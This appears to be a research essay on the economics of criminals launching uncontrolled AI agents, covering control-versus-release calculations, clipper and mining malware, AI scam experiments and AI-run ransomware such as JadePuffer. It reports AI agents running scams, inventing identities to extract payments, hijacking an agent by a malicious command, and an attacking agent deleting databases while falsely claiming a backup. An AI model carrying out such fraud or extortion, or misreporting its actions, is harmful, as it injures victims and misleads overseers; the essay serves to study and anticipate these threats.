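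If a few copies stopped paying the launcher, they would have more money to spend on making further copies. Suppose 99 of 100 agents send half their surplus to the launcher and one keeps everything. If the money they keep lets the payers grow by 25% a month and the non-payer's line by 50%, there would be as many non-payers as payers after about 25 months. The launcher's income would keep growing during that time, because the payers would be multiplying too. It would start to fall only if the two groups were competing for the same victims or computers and the non-payers were winning. A launcher who wanted money for only a year or two might not care.

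Agents can also lose the money through mistakes or theft. Marino and Juels report that an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone cryptocurrency tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had slipped it a malicious command. Nobody can normally undo a blockchain transaction, but an owner can fix the fault before it happens again.

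### The price of a simple agent

The best reply to these worries is that the launcher could use a very simple agent. LoPucki thinks a basic program on a computer costing a few hundred dollars could run a small business, such as the vending machine network Bayern imagined, in which software pays people to install and restock the machines. The business might support itself within months and then run for years. A program this simple can't reinterpret "surplus" or produce successors that behave differently, and its code only lets it send the surplus to the launcher.

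A launcher could try to combine this reliability with a language model's abilities by letting the model do the work while a fixed program handles the wallet. Hardware can protect such a program. Hu and Fangting describe trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a computer in which an agent can hold keys that nobody can extract, not even the person who deployed it. This would keep thieves from copying the keys, but it would also stop the launcher from taking the money by hand if the payments failed. The model could also still waste money on running costs or persuade people to pay into another wallet.

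LoPucki acknowledges that the life of a simple business is limited by its program's "inability to adapt to changing circumstances". That may be tolerable for vending machines, but criminal software needs the kind of constant upkeep that Conti paid for. A fixed agent would keep using the same methods after defenders had learned to block them.

An agent can be profitable even if it doesn't last long. Suppose a simple agent sends back $100 a month and has a one in four chance of failing for good after each payment. On average it will make four payments, or $400, so it is worth launching if it costs less than that. If defenders learn to recognise it and the chance of failure rises to one in two, the average falls to $200. The launcher could help the agent last longer by letting it change its methods, but would then have to trust it to keep paying.

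## When giving up control would pay

An agent that sends money back by itself can be worth launching but still earn its launcher less than an agent they control. Whether a launcher gains by releasing an agent (giving up control of it at launch) depends on how much income they lose and how much risk they avoid, which a short calculation can compare.

### The break-even condition

The method comes from the economics of crime. Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay from 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to be better off than if they spent the same time and resources on something else. If an offence brings in Y, and the offender has a probability p of a conviction that costs them f, their expected utility is

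EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U measures how much a sum of money is worth to them. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, this simplifies to Y − pf, the income minus the expected punishment.

A launcher can apply this to both options. Let r be the agent's monthly revenue. A share a of it reaches the launcher if they keep control, and a share b if they don't. The monthly chance of capture is h with control and k without it, and capture costs the launcher L. If running costs are the same either way, they cancel out. The launcher then expects ar − hL a month with control and br − kL without it, so control is better when

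(a − b)r > (h − k)L

The left side is the income the launcher gives up by releasing the agent, and the right side is the expected loss they avoid.

L has to include a dollar value for time in prison. Becker calculated this by adding the earnings an offender forgoes to the value they place on lost freedom and consumption. Someone making $9,000 a month would forgo $432,000 over four years, before counting the loss of freedom.

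Only the extra risk from keeping control counts against it. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) makes the same kind of comparison for links between members of a criminal group. In its example, a link makes the first member more cooperative, which is worth 1 to the group, but if the police catch the second member, they find the first too. The group loses 2 for each arrest, and the police have an independent one in four chance of catching each member. The link does damage only when the police catch the second member and would otherwise have missed the first, so the expected loss is 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 3/8. That is less than the benefit of 1, so the group gains by making the link. By the same reasoning, a launcher whom the police would have caught anyway loses nothing by keeping a command link.

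### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose an agent earns $10,000 a month. The launcher receives 90% of this while keeping close control of the agent and 30% after releasing it. Capture would cost $500,000, and after release it has a 0.2% chance of happening each month.

Close control brings in an extra $6,000 a month. If it carries a 1% monthly chance of capture, releasing the agent would avoid an expected loss of $4,000, so the launcher should keep control. If the chance is 2%, release would avoid a loss of $9,000 and is the better choice. The extra income and the avoided loss are equal at 1.4%.

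Light control might return 80% of the revenue with a 0.5% chance of capture.

| Arrangement | Monthly income | Chance of capture | Expected loss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close control, lower risk | $9,000 | 1% | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Close control, higher risk | $9,000 | 2% | $10,000 | −$1,000 |
| Light control | $8,000 | 0.5% | $2,500 | $5,500 |
| Release | $3,000 | 0.2% | $1,000 | $2,000 |

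In the higher-risk case, release beats close control, but close control is worse than not running the agent at all. The launcher could also switch to light control, which earns $5,500 a month, compared with $2,000 for release. Release would earn more than light control only if the chance of capture under light control rose above 1.2%. Anyone arguing for release therefore has to show that it beats light control as well as close control.

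With these shares, greater safety alone can't make release the best choice. Even a launcher the police could never find after release would receive only $3,000 a month. For release to match light control, the agent would have to send back 65% of its revenue instead of 30%.

Harsher punishment doesn't make release the best choice either. If the chances of capture stay the same, release is better than light control only once capture costs the launcher more than about $1.67 million. But release stops being profitable at $1.5 million and light control at $1.6 million, so by then the launcher would do better to launch nothing.

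Different numbers could reverse these results, particularly if light control were nearly as risky as close control. But attackers seem to use something like light control. In a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, AI did 80–90% of the work and a human stepped in only at critical decision points, according to TechTalks' *How Anthropic discovered and blocked an AI-orchestrated cyber attack* (2025). Spies aren't trying to make money from their agents, though, so the case shows only that the arrangement can work.

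The JadePuffer attack is closer to ordinary crime. *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, rejects Sysdig's description of the attack as fully automated. It says a human still directed the choice of targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attacks at every stage. If so, whoever launched the attack had more than light control over it.

### How much the answer depends on the numbers

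Nobody knows the real values of h and k. *One view on the scattered fight against cybercrime* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how analysts at the security company Orange Cyberdefense, who knew of no public summary of police action against cybercrime, compiled 418 publicly announced actions from 2021 to mid-2025. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* calls the enforcement record thin and cites the FBI's report for 2025, which counted more than a million cybercrime complaints and $20.87 billion in losses. Dividing arrests by complaints wouldn't give h, because one criminal can cause thousands of complaints.

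A low h favours control, because release can't save the launcher more than hL, the whole expected loss under control. With a 0.1% monthly chance of capture and a loss of $500,000, hL is $500 a month, much less than the $6,000 of income that the launcher gives up in the example. Criminals who think the police will never catch them therefore have little reason to give up income for more protection.

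The timing also depends on the launcher's attitude to risk. Keeping control brings more money in most months but a larger chance of disaster, so a cautious launcher would release the agent somewhat before the break-even point, while one who enjoys risk would keep control past it. Becker thought offenders generally preferred risk, because the likelihood of punishment seemed to deter them more than its severity. But Davis (1988), in *Time and Punishment*, showed that likelihood can deter more than severity whatever a criminal's attitude to risk, so Becker's evidence doesn't settle which kind of launcher is more common.

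Davis's argument concerns time, which the monthly comparison also leaves out. Capture brings punishment and ends a criminal's future income, so the sooner criminals expect detection, the more heavily they should discount that income. This makes release more attractive. If the launcher carries on until capture, close control with a 1% monthly risk would last 100 months on average and leave $400,000 after the loss of $500,000. Release would last 500 months on average and leave $1 million.

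But release would take about 18 years to catch up with close control, and the agent would have to keep paying all that time. Few launchers would plan that far ahead for criminal software. On the same assumptions, light control would leave $1.1 million and stay ahead of release throughout.

A launcher can also keep control while it seems safe and give it up later, but they can't take back an agent they have already released. That is a reason to wait when h is uncertain. Waiting also carries a risk, because cutting the link later doesn't erase any evidence the launcher has already left.

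### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality assumes that an agent earns the same whether or not anyone controls it, but Qu and colleagues suggest that it might earn more when nobody does. They argue that many of the risks to an agent come from outside platforms, which can suspend its accounts, limit its access or change their policies, so an agent that depends less on any one platform should earn more over the long run. They therefore think full self-sovereignty could benefit developers financially, despite the objection that developers won't build such agents because less control could mean less profit.

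This is a good argument for making an agent independent of its hosting company, but a weaker one for making it independent of its launcher. An agent that can move between hosts can still accept its launcher's instructions, so revenue rises whether the launcher keeps control or gives it up. If release raised revenue by itself, the agent in the example would have to earn about $16,700 a month to match close control at the lower risk, and about $21,700 to match light control.

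Release could reduce the punishment as well as the chance of capture. LoPucki gives the example of someone who sets a general goal, such as maximising financial return, and leaves the method to the algorithm. If the algorithm then commits a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove intent and may have to settle for a lesser charge of reckless initiation. Someone who launched an agent specifically to commit fraud would find this defence hard to use. Even if it worked perfectly, the launcher would be left with the same $3,000 a month as in a release with no risk of capture.

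One-off payments change the comparison more. If a client pays the launcher in full before launch, the launcher gets the same amount either way, so a equals b and the left side of the inequality is zero. Releasing the agent is then better if it reduces the risk of capture even slightly. The same is true when the profit never passes through the agent, as with an attack on a rival shop.

Other schemes earn money only because someone can stop them. RUSI points out that ransomware groups developed brands partly to establish trust when negotiating with victims. A victim who knew that nobody could call off the agent would have less reason to pay. If releasing the agent halved its revenue, the launcher's expected gain in the example would fall from $2,000 to $500 a month.

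An uncontrolled agent could also harm its launcher directly. Qu and colleagues mention the novel *Daemon*, in which a program outlives its creator and hires killers to murder two programmers who helped launch it. A more ordinary danger is that the agent attracts attention its launcher would have avoided.

*Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) describes how human groups deal with this problem. In Shapiro's model, a leader knows which target would best serve the cause and an operative doesn't. The leader can send a message, but this makes it more likely that the government will identify them and the attack will fail. If the leader stays silent, the operative may choose a target that damages the cause, even if the two want the same thing. In 2005 senior leaders of al-Qaida in Iraq took the risk of writing to a cell in Ramadi. They told it to be more careful about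 whom it killed, or people would "start fighting us in the streets".

Terrorist groups have also kept organisation charts and expense reports, and the US military has captured more than a million documents in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere. Terrorists face death as well as prison, so L is very large for them, yet many groups have still thought control worth the risk. This is only indirect evidence about criminals, because terrorist leaders need control to serve a political aim. But researchers who study organised crime describe much the same problem in profit-making groups as a trade-off between efficiency and secrecy, which *Organizing Crime* (2022) applies to the Sicilian Mafia.

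Finally, launchers may misjudge the risks and rewards of giving up control. After police seized websites that sold denial-of-service attacks, which knock a site offline by flooding it with traffic, members of a hacking forum came to see the business as riskier and the police as more capable, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). The overall effects on the market still appeared short-lived. Launchers who overestimate the danger of keeping control, or are too confident that an agent will keep sending them money, might release one when keeping control would be the better choice. Even if release is rarely profitable, some people will try it, and many of them will have misjudged the odds.

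### Where the two views part

People who disagree about whether a criminal would want an ownerless agent usually disagree about at least one of four questions.

1. Can income return unaided? This determines b. In the example, release beats close control at the lower risk only if the agent sends back more than half its revenue. Qu and colleagues expect designs that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones, because developers have a financial interest in them. That makes a positive b likely at launch, but doesn't show that the payments would last.

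2. Must someone be able to stop the harm? If victims pay for a promise to stop, release reduces the revenue itself. If they hand over money without expecting anything to stop, as in many frauds, this problem doesn't arise. The launcher's own need for a way to stop the agent is a separate cost, which can apply even when victims don't care.

3. Is the profit made outside the agent? If so, the launcher doesn't need the agent to send anything back, and a and b may be equal. Control could still be useful for limiting the damage or choosing when it happens.

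4. Does cutting the link reduce the risk of arrest? This determines h − k. Baccara and Bar-Isaac distinguish between police who watch particular people, for example through their phone calls and bank records, and police who look for criminal activity and catch the most active members more often. Cutting the link does little for a launcher whom the police are already watching. It helps more when the police start from the agent's crimes and the command link would have led them back to the launcher. But payments can lead back too, so a launcher who arranges for a larger b may also get a larger k.

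## Fraud and theft that run unattended

If criminals can profit from an AI agent they launched but don't control, fraud is a likely way to do it, because victims usually pay before they realise anything is wrong. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams sent by message, describes investment scams in which the scammer has typically disappeared by the time the victim has paid.

In a fraud, the criminal finds victims, wins their trust, takes their money and cashes it out. An ownerless agent would have to handle at least the first three steps by itself, and whoever launched it would need some way to cash out the money.

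### Which stages still need people

The most detailed account of who does what in a fraud operation covers romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend or court someone online for weeks and then steer them to a fake investment site. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from these operations for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking.

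In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, largely by following scripts. The other 13% were upper management, who took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technical systems. Once workers had won a victim's trust, they had to hand the victim to a senior specialist. Insiders consistently described this final stage as too critical to automate, since one mistake could waste weeks of work.

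The 87% is a share of the staff. It indicates how much labour language models might replace, not how much of the fraud could run without its owners. The chatting is the easiest work to automate, and the owners had already delegated it to people who never handled the money.

Digital currency makes it much easier to collect payments without people involved, but it helps less with converting the money to ordinary currency. A bank transfer needs a receiving account. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), criminals commonly route stolen money through "mule" accounts, whose unwitting owners they recruit with job offers or romance scams. Someone has to find these people and replace them when banks close the accounts. A cryptocurrency address needs no bank's approval, and whoever launches the agent can choose one beforehand. Software can then collect a payment and send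 it to that person without anyone's help.

A launcher who uses cryptocurrency can get paid without money mules but may struggle to spend the money. They usually still have to convert it to ordinary money, and an exchange can ask who they are or turn them away.

### Malware with a fixed payment address

Two older kinds of malware send money to an address the criminal chose in advance. Mining malware makes a hijacked computer do the calculations that earn new cryptocurrency, and the reward goes to the criminal's wallet. A "clipper" waits for someone to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the criminal's, so the victim pays the criminal by mistake. Both can earn money without further orders and without gaining anyone's trust.

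*Phorpiex botnet is back with a new Twizt* (Bukhteyev, 2021) reports that the botnet's command servers shut down in July 2021 and stayed inactive for about two months. Its clipper kept stealing during that time because hundreds of thousands of infected computers already had the addresses they needed. In the year to November 2021, which includes the shutdown, Phorpiex diverted 969 payments worth almost $500,000 at the prices of the time.

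One of the Phorpiex botnet's Bitcoin wallets, which first appeared in 2018, had received 11 bitcoins in more than 500 payments. By 2021 the servers that commanded the copies of the malware using that wallet were offline, but the copies were still active. Some of the money probably arrived before the servers went down, but Phorpiex is still good evidence that malware can send money to its operators when nobody is commanding it.

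In late August 2021 someone, apparently the owners of Phorpiex, announced on a criminal forum that they were going out of business and selling the source code. Less than two weeks later the command servers were running again and distributing a new version of the software, which let infected computers pass the operators' orders to one another. Bukhteyev didn't know whether a sale had gone through, but whoever was running the botnet had worked to make its command link harder to cut. The clipper alone might not have justified that effort, since Phorpiex also sent extortion spam and spread ransomware, which need fresh orders.

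The announcement also shows that criminals can try to sell a business they control. Someone who no longer controls an agent they released could sell only the right to its future payments, which the buyer could not enforce.

Clippers seem to earn little compared with ransomware. In *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023) traced $2.8 million in Bitcoin to 22 clipper families, more than a third of it to a single family. Using the same method, they traced $115.5 million to ransomware. Such estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. Their estimate for one ransomware family rose from $63,000 to $2.47 million when they found nearly all of its payment addresses. Their estimate for one type of scam was about 500 times too high until they excluded some addresses that belonged to exchanges. Correcting an error that affected only clippers could close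 the gap with ransomware, but ransomware groups' addresses are hard to find too.

The best figures on how long this kind of income lasts come from mining malware. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) analysed about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019. They identified the criminals' wallets and looked up the payments from mining pools, which combine many computers' work and share out the rewards. They found 2,235 campaigns that had mined Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for anonymity, and had together earned about $58 million.

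Ten campaigns mined more than all the others put together. About 90% mined less than 100 Monero each, worth around $7,800 at the average price in the study, and about 63% lasted less than a year. Of the 15 that mined the most, eight lasted four years.

Upkeep probably explains part of the difference. Monero changed its mining algorithm from time to time, and a miner without the right update stopped earning. Only 28% of the campaigns were active after the April 2018 change, 11% after the October 2018 change and 3.5% after the March 2019 change. The last figure may be too low because the data ended a month later. A third of the 15 biggest campaigns outlasted the October change, compared with 9% of the smallest, though many of the small ones might have ended soon anyway.

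Some of the outdated miners kept using their victims' computers and electricity while earning nothing for the criminals. An ownerless agent could likewise keep doing harm after its source of income failed.

At least some successful operators were still sending commands to their software. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the wallets of the most profitable campaign, which had mined about $20 million worth of Monero, to the largest pools. After a pool banned two of the wallets, the operator moved to another pool, but the campaign's income still fell considerably. The operators of a second campaign also switched pools after a ban, and they kept their software working through the October change. Without a way to send commands, both campaigns could have kept mining for a pool that no longer paid them.

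### Experiments with AI scammers

Miners and clippers steal without any conversation with the victim. Language models could let frauds that depend on conversation run unattended too, and several experiments have tested parts of this.

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, gave a voice agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o a web browser and instructions for five common phone scams. The agent attempted each scam five times, with a researcher playing a credulous victim who handed over passwords and security codes. It succeeded in 36% of the attempts, and each success cost under $0.75 on average. The bank transfer worked once in five attempts, moving real money in 26 actions and about three minutes. Many of the failures came from mishearing a username or password.

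These success rates are mostly out of date because models have improved so much. But the agent never had to persuade a doubtful victim, and the researchers didn't test what a criminal would do with the money next.

To compare AI and human persuasion, Gressel and colleagues asked 22 volunteers to chat with each of two new acquaintances for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One was a person with six hours of training and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers believed both were human. The agent could start conversations, remember earlier days and delay its replies as a person would. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the humans persuaded 18% (about four).

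The AI's lead may not carry over to real fraud. The human partners weren't experienced scammers, the AI and the humans recommended different apps, and installing an app is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, whereas real targets can ignore the first message. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that a model can win trust over a week, which is most of what the 87% of staff do.

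The largest of these experiments, reported in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), tested a much simpler fraud. Ten language models each played a seller who offers free patio furniture online and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. The seller's instructions included the payment accounts, so where the money would go was fixed from the start. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, usually by the third exchange. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

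The guarded buyer, who wanted to know who the seller was, paid in 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scheme. The other three buyers paid in 87% to 92%. Some sellers got past the guarded buyer by inventing an identity. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations and got paid in all 16. Real people may be harder to fool, since Squire instructed the buyers to want the furniture and told them they were in a simulation.

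All three experiments left out the first and last stages of a fraud.

| Experiment | Finding victims | Winning trust | Taking payment | Cash-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | No | No | Yes, including a real bank transfer | No |
| Gressel and colleagues | No | Yes, with 22 people | Only a harmless app | No |
| Squire | No | Yes, with simulated buyers | Simulated | No |

Squire notes that a working scam also needs a real listing, an account that survives the marketplace's moderators and a way to move the money. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise lists access to delivery infrastructure among the remaining limits on AI-run fraud, along with slow responses and unconvincing personas.

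Actual scammers had automated less than the experiments might suggest. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 into 2025, and all of them reported using ChatGPT every day, mostly by copying text in and out by hand. Some operations had automated the first contact with victims, but nobody reported automating a whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. That obstacle may not last, since the seller's side in Squire's test cost less than half a cent per payment for four of the models, although a three-message sale is much less work than a month of courtship.

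### Why unattended fraud decays

Each victim who complains makes it easier for banks and platforms to recognise the next attempt. Defenders can also pose as victims. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system in which a language model talked to real scammers over five months to find out which bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets they used. Banks can then flag and disable the accounts. An unattended agent that tells every interested person where to send money could reveal its only account to a defender in its first conversation.

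*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* predicts that scammers will respond to scambaiting with agents that can tell fake victims from real ones, and that defenders will then improve their own agents. A criminal who launched an agent nobody controls would have to hope that it could keep up by itself.

Cryptocurrency addresses last longer than bank accounts because nobody can stop a Bitcoin address from receiving money, which helps explain how Phorpiex could use the same wallet for years. But mining pools can refuse to pay a wallet. Exchanges can also refuse to convert what is in it, so the balance may keep growing after the money has become hard to spend.

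Some schemes fail before they have time to decay. In September 2025 an attacker took over a software developer's account and added address-swapping code to packages with more than a billion downloads. Security software detected the change within minutes, and most of the altered packages were gone within hours, according to United Nations University. The Security Alliance, a group that responds to cryptocurrency hacks, found that the attacker had taken about five cents' worth of one cryptocurrency and $20 of another, The Defiant reported. SolanaFloor's *A Large-Scale Supply Chain Attack Raises Alarm Across Crypto* put the total at $503. A command link would hardly have helped the attacker, who had so little time to use it.

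An AI agent might last longer than a clipper by changing its story or opening new accounts. But if the launcher sets a payment address the agent can't change, the income stops when someone blocks that address. An agent that can replace a blocked address can also replace a working one, so the launcher would have to trust it to keep paying. Choosing several addresses in advance would only postpone the problem.

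Even with a fixed address, an agent may not collect money for it. In Squire's test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 often stayed in role but dropped the fraud. In one conversation it offered to play "an honest version of Dave", the seller, and let the buyer pay on delivery. It agreed to payment on delivery in 88 of 120 conversations and collected money in advance in only 25. Kimi, given the same instructions, collected money in 99.

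Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less consistent. It recognised the possible scam in 105 conversations and took the money in 65 of them. A launcher could discover this by testing the agent beforehand, and choose a different model. But a test wouldn't reveal a change that came only after the agent had met real victims or moved to a newer model.

If the criminal who launches an agent keeps light control over it, the agent can ask for a new payment address when the old one fails. The criminal then doesn't have to choose between a rigid agent and one that manages its own income.

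### Where release comes closest to paying

A clipper or a miner initially sends its operator the same amount of money whether or not anyone controls it. In the break-even condition, b starts equal to a, so release costs almost nothing at first. The cost grows as defenders respond and the software goes out of date. The best candidates for release are therefore small, simple thefts that will end soon anyway.

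For a larger scheme, upkeep can easily protect more income than it costs. Judging by Conti's payroll list, its reverse engineers earned about $1,460 a month each. Employing one full-time for a year at that rate would cost about $17,500, less than 4% of what Phorpiex's clipper took in a year. The engineer would cover that salary by keeping the clipper running for an extra two weeks.

Many thefts earn too little to pay an engineer. A scheme that earns $20 a month doesn't justify even an hour of anyone's time each week. Its operator might reasonably stop maintaining it but still has reason to keep the password, which costs nothing and would be useful if the price of the stolen cryptocurrency rose or an easy repair could restart the payments.

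Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting scammers are ever caught, so fear of arrest may be only a weak reason for them to give up the password. The risk may be different for people who run clippers and miners.

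## Extortion and the need to keep a promise

Unlike most fraud victims, extortion victims know they are dealing with a criminal. They pay because they expect the criminal to do something in return, such as unlock their files or keep stolen records private. An ownerless agent could make the same demands as a human gang, but victims would pay only if they believed it would keep its promise when nobody could make it do so.

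### What the victim is buying

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a threat needs an accompanying assurance. A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder for taking another step must also convince the intruder that standing still is safe, because an intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

Ransomware victims can already see the damage, so the criminal mainly has to convince them that paying will undo it. Suppose the locked data is worth V to the victim, and paying gives them a chance q of getting it back. If they have no other way to recover the data and care only about the average outcome, the most they should pay is

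qV

If the data is worth $1 million and recovery is 90% likely, the victim could reasonably pay up to $900,000. If recovery is only 5% likely, the limit is $50,000, even though the criminal has done the same damage.

Backups reduce both limits. If the victim's backups have a 60% chance of working, the victim needs the key only in the other 40% of cases, and the limits fall to $360,000 and $20,000.

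In the earlier example, an agent earned $10,000 a month after release and sent 30% of it to its launcher, whose expected loss from capture was $1,000 a month. Suppose the $10,000 came from victims who were 90% confident of recovery, and that ransoms fall in proportion to confidence. The launcher's share would then cover the expected loss only while confidence stayed above 30%. At 5% confidence, the agent would earn about $560 a month and send the launcher about $170.

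Victims need much less trust to pay a small ransom. Even with a 5% chance of recovery, paying $300 makes sense if the files are worth more than $6,000. An agent that demanded small sums from thousands of people could earn something even if hardly anyone believed it.

### JadePuffer's missing key

The JadePuffer attack shows how an unsupervised AI agent can ruin its own extortion deal. Sysdig, which published its account on July 1 (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*), described the attack as the first that an AI agent ran from start to finish.

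The agent broke into a server used for building AI applications, searched it for passwords and then attacked its real target, a separate production server. It ran more than 600 distinct pieces of code. When a login failed, it worked out the cause and was running a fix 31 seconds later. It also wrote comments in its code explaining its choices, including which databases offered the best return. Clark takes the speed and the comments as evidence that a model was carrying out the attack.

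The agent encrypted all 1,342 configuration records on the target server, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand. But the encryption program generated a random key, displayed it once, and did not save it or send it anywhere. The agent could evidently read its programs' output, so a copy might have survived in the attacker's logs, but Clark treats the key as lost. The agent then deleted entire databases. In a code comment, it claimed to have already backed them up to another machine, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

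If the key was lost, the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. A victim who didn't know that might still have paid, so a criminal can make some money from a promise they can't keep, at least until people hear that paying doesn't work.

The attacker may not have been able to collect the money either. The Bitcoin address in the demand is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, which language models will have seen many times in training. It also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, and someone moves every deposit out immediately. Clark offers two explanations. The model may have reproduced the address from memory, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger who takes money people send there by mistake. Or the attacker may control the wallet and have given its address to the agent. The second would be quite a coincidence, but Sysdig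 couldn't see the agent's instructions and doesn't choose between them.

If the first explanation is right, the person who launched the agent could send it commands but had no way to receive the money, and a victim's ransom would have gone to someone unconnected with the crime. The launcher could have prevented this by taking a minute or so to read the demand before the agent posted it.

### Who was behind the agent

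Sysdig's evidence is compatible with RUSI's view that a person was directing the attack. The agent already had the main password for the target's database when it connected, and Clark doesn't know where the password came from, so a person may have supplied it. *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast with Clark and a colleague as guests, also refers to a threat actor directing the agent.

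JadePuffer therefore wasn't an ownerless agent, so the attack can't show how victims would respond to one. But it is evidence that a capable agent can carry out a difficult break-in and still fail at the simple step that makes a ransom worth paying.

The operator's next attack looked more like a business operation. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the operator returned to the same server later in July with a purpose-built ransomware program. It targeted about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, which Sysdig estimates can cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. This time the program locked the encryption key with a public key built into the program, so whoever held the matching private key could unlock the victim's files.

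The new ransom note promised a decryption key within 48 hours and threatened to delete it if the victim didn't make contact within seven days. It also claimed that each victim had a different key, so a victim who paid couldn't help the others. The note no longer gave a Bitcoin address and instead told victims to email the same address as before for payment instructions.

Nobody has shown that the operator would have sent a key. Still, after an attack that left no keys to sell, the operator switched to a tool that made it possible to keep the promise, and asked victims to get in touch. The operator may have made these changes for other reasons, since the new tool was better in many ways. But an agent nobody controlled would have kept destroying keys with the first program unless it detected the fault itself.

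### WannaCry's payments

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files and spread around the world in May 2017. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that the worm, apparently meant to raise money for North Korea, infected about 230,000 systems and caused roughly $1 billion in damage.

The WannaCry worm raised very little money for its attackers. *WannaCrypt victims paid out over $140k in Bitcoin to get files unscrambled* (The Register, 2017) reports that the worm's wallets had received 338 payments, worth about $142,000, by August 3, 2017. That is one payment for every 680 infected systems, although a single organisation could own many infected systems. The worm did about $7,000 of damage for each dollar the attackers received.

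The payment system was a large part of the problem. Most ransomware gives each victim an identification number and a separate wallet, so the criminals know who has paid. WannaCry didn't seem to have a way to match a payment to a victim, as Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) explained two days after the outbreak began. The wallets had already received more than $33,000, but Check Point knew of no one who had got their files back, and it told victims not to pay.

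The shared wallets may have been an accident. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Symantec attributed them to a bug and found that the attackers soon released a corrected version. Symantec concluded from the correction that the attackers were mainly after money. But most of the infected computers had the faulty version, and the attackers couldn't repair those by releasing a new one.

Researchers at McAfee, another security company, found the fault puzzling because the rest of the worm was so well made. CircleID's *Major flaw in WannaCry raises questions was it ransomware* (2017) describes their doubts that the attackers ever intended to return the files. But a criminal who only wanted to cause damage wouldn't have needed to fix the payments, so Symantec's explanation is somewhat more convincing.

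WannaCry had buttons for contacting the attackers and checking a payment. According to ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*, some victims reportedly got their files back just by telling the attackers they had paid, without any proof. If those reports are true, a person answering messages partly made up for the broken software. But victims could also fool that person by lying about having paid, and anyone who heard about this had even less reason to pay.

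The $142,000 that WannaCry collected might have greatly pleased a small-time criminal, but the attackers left it untouched for almost three months. The last payment before they moved it arrived on July 24. An ownerless worm could probably have earned a similar sum, since the automatic part of WannaCry's payment system did little more than display an address. Much larger sums would have required victims to believe the promise that paying would restore their files.

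### Software that can't unlock the files

Criminals who keep control can also break their promises by accident. A ransomware program called Sicarii creates a new pair of keys each time it runs, encrypts the victim's files and then throws away the key needed to unlock them. According to Computer Weekly, the security company Halcyon assessed with moderate confidence that Sicarii's developers had used AI tools, which might have contributed to the mistake. Halcyon advised victims to assume that paying wouldn't restore their data unless someone independently confirmed that the defect had been fixed.

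Coveware's *Nitrogen ransomware ESXi malware has a bug* (2026) describes a similar fault. The ransomware overwrites four bytes of one of its own keys. No unlocking key exists for the damaged version, so the attackers can't decrypt the files, even in a test.

A criminal who controls such a program can't help the people it has already hit, but its developers can repair it and then prove to future victims that it works by unlocking a few files. Without someone to make the repair, a warning like Halcyon's could keep reducing the agent's income indefinitely. A good AI agent might find and fix the bug alone, but JadePuffer's agent corrected a failed login within seconds and didn't correct its handling of the key. The failed login produced an error message, whereas losing the key produced none, and a victim would discover the loss only later.

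### How many victims pay

Coveware, which is owned by Veeam, helps extortion victims respond and negotiate. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of Coveware's cases ended in payment in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest quarterly rate Coveware has recorded. The rate was 15% among victims whose data the attackers had stolen but not encrypted. Two years earlier, the overall rate was 36%.

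Both rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) treats this as ordinary variation. Nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment, and the median payment was $400,000.

GuidePoint, another company that negotiates for victims, had a similar result. Just under 21% of its 29 clients paid in the third quarter, compared with half of 18 a year earlier (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). Only about six clients paid, but they paid an average of $321,000.

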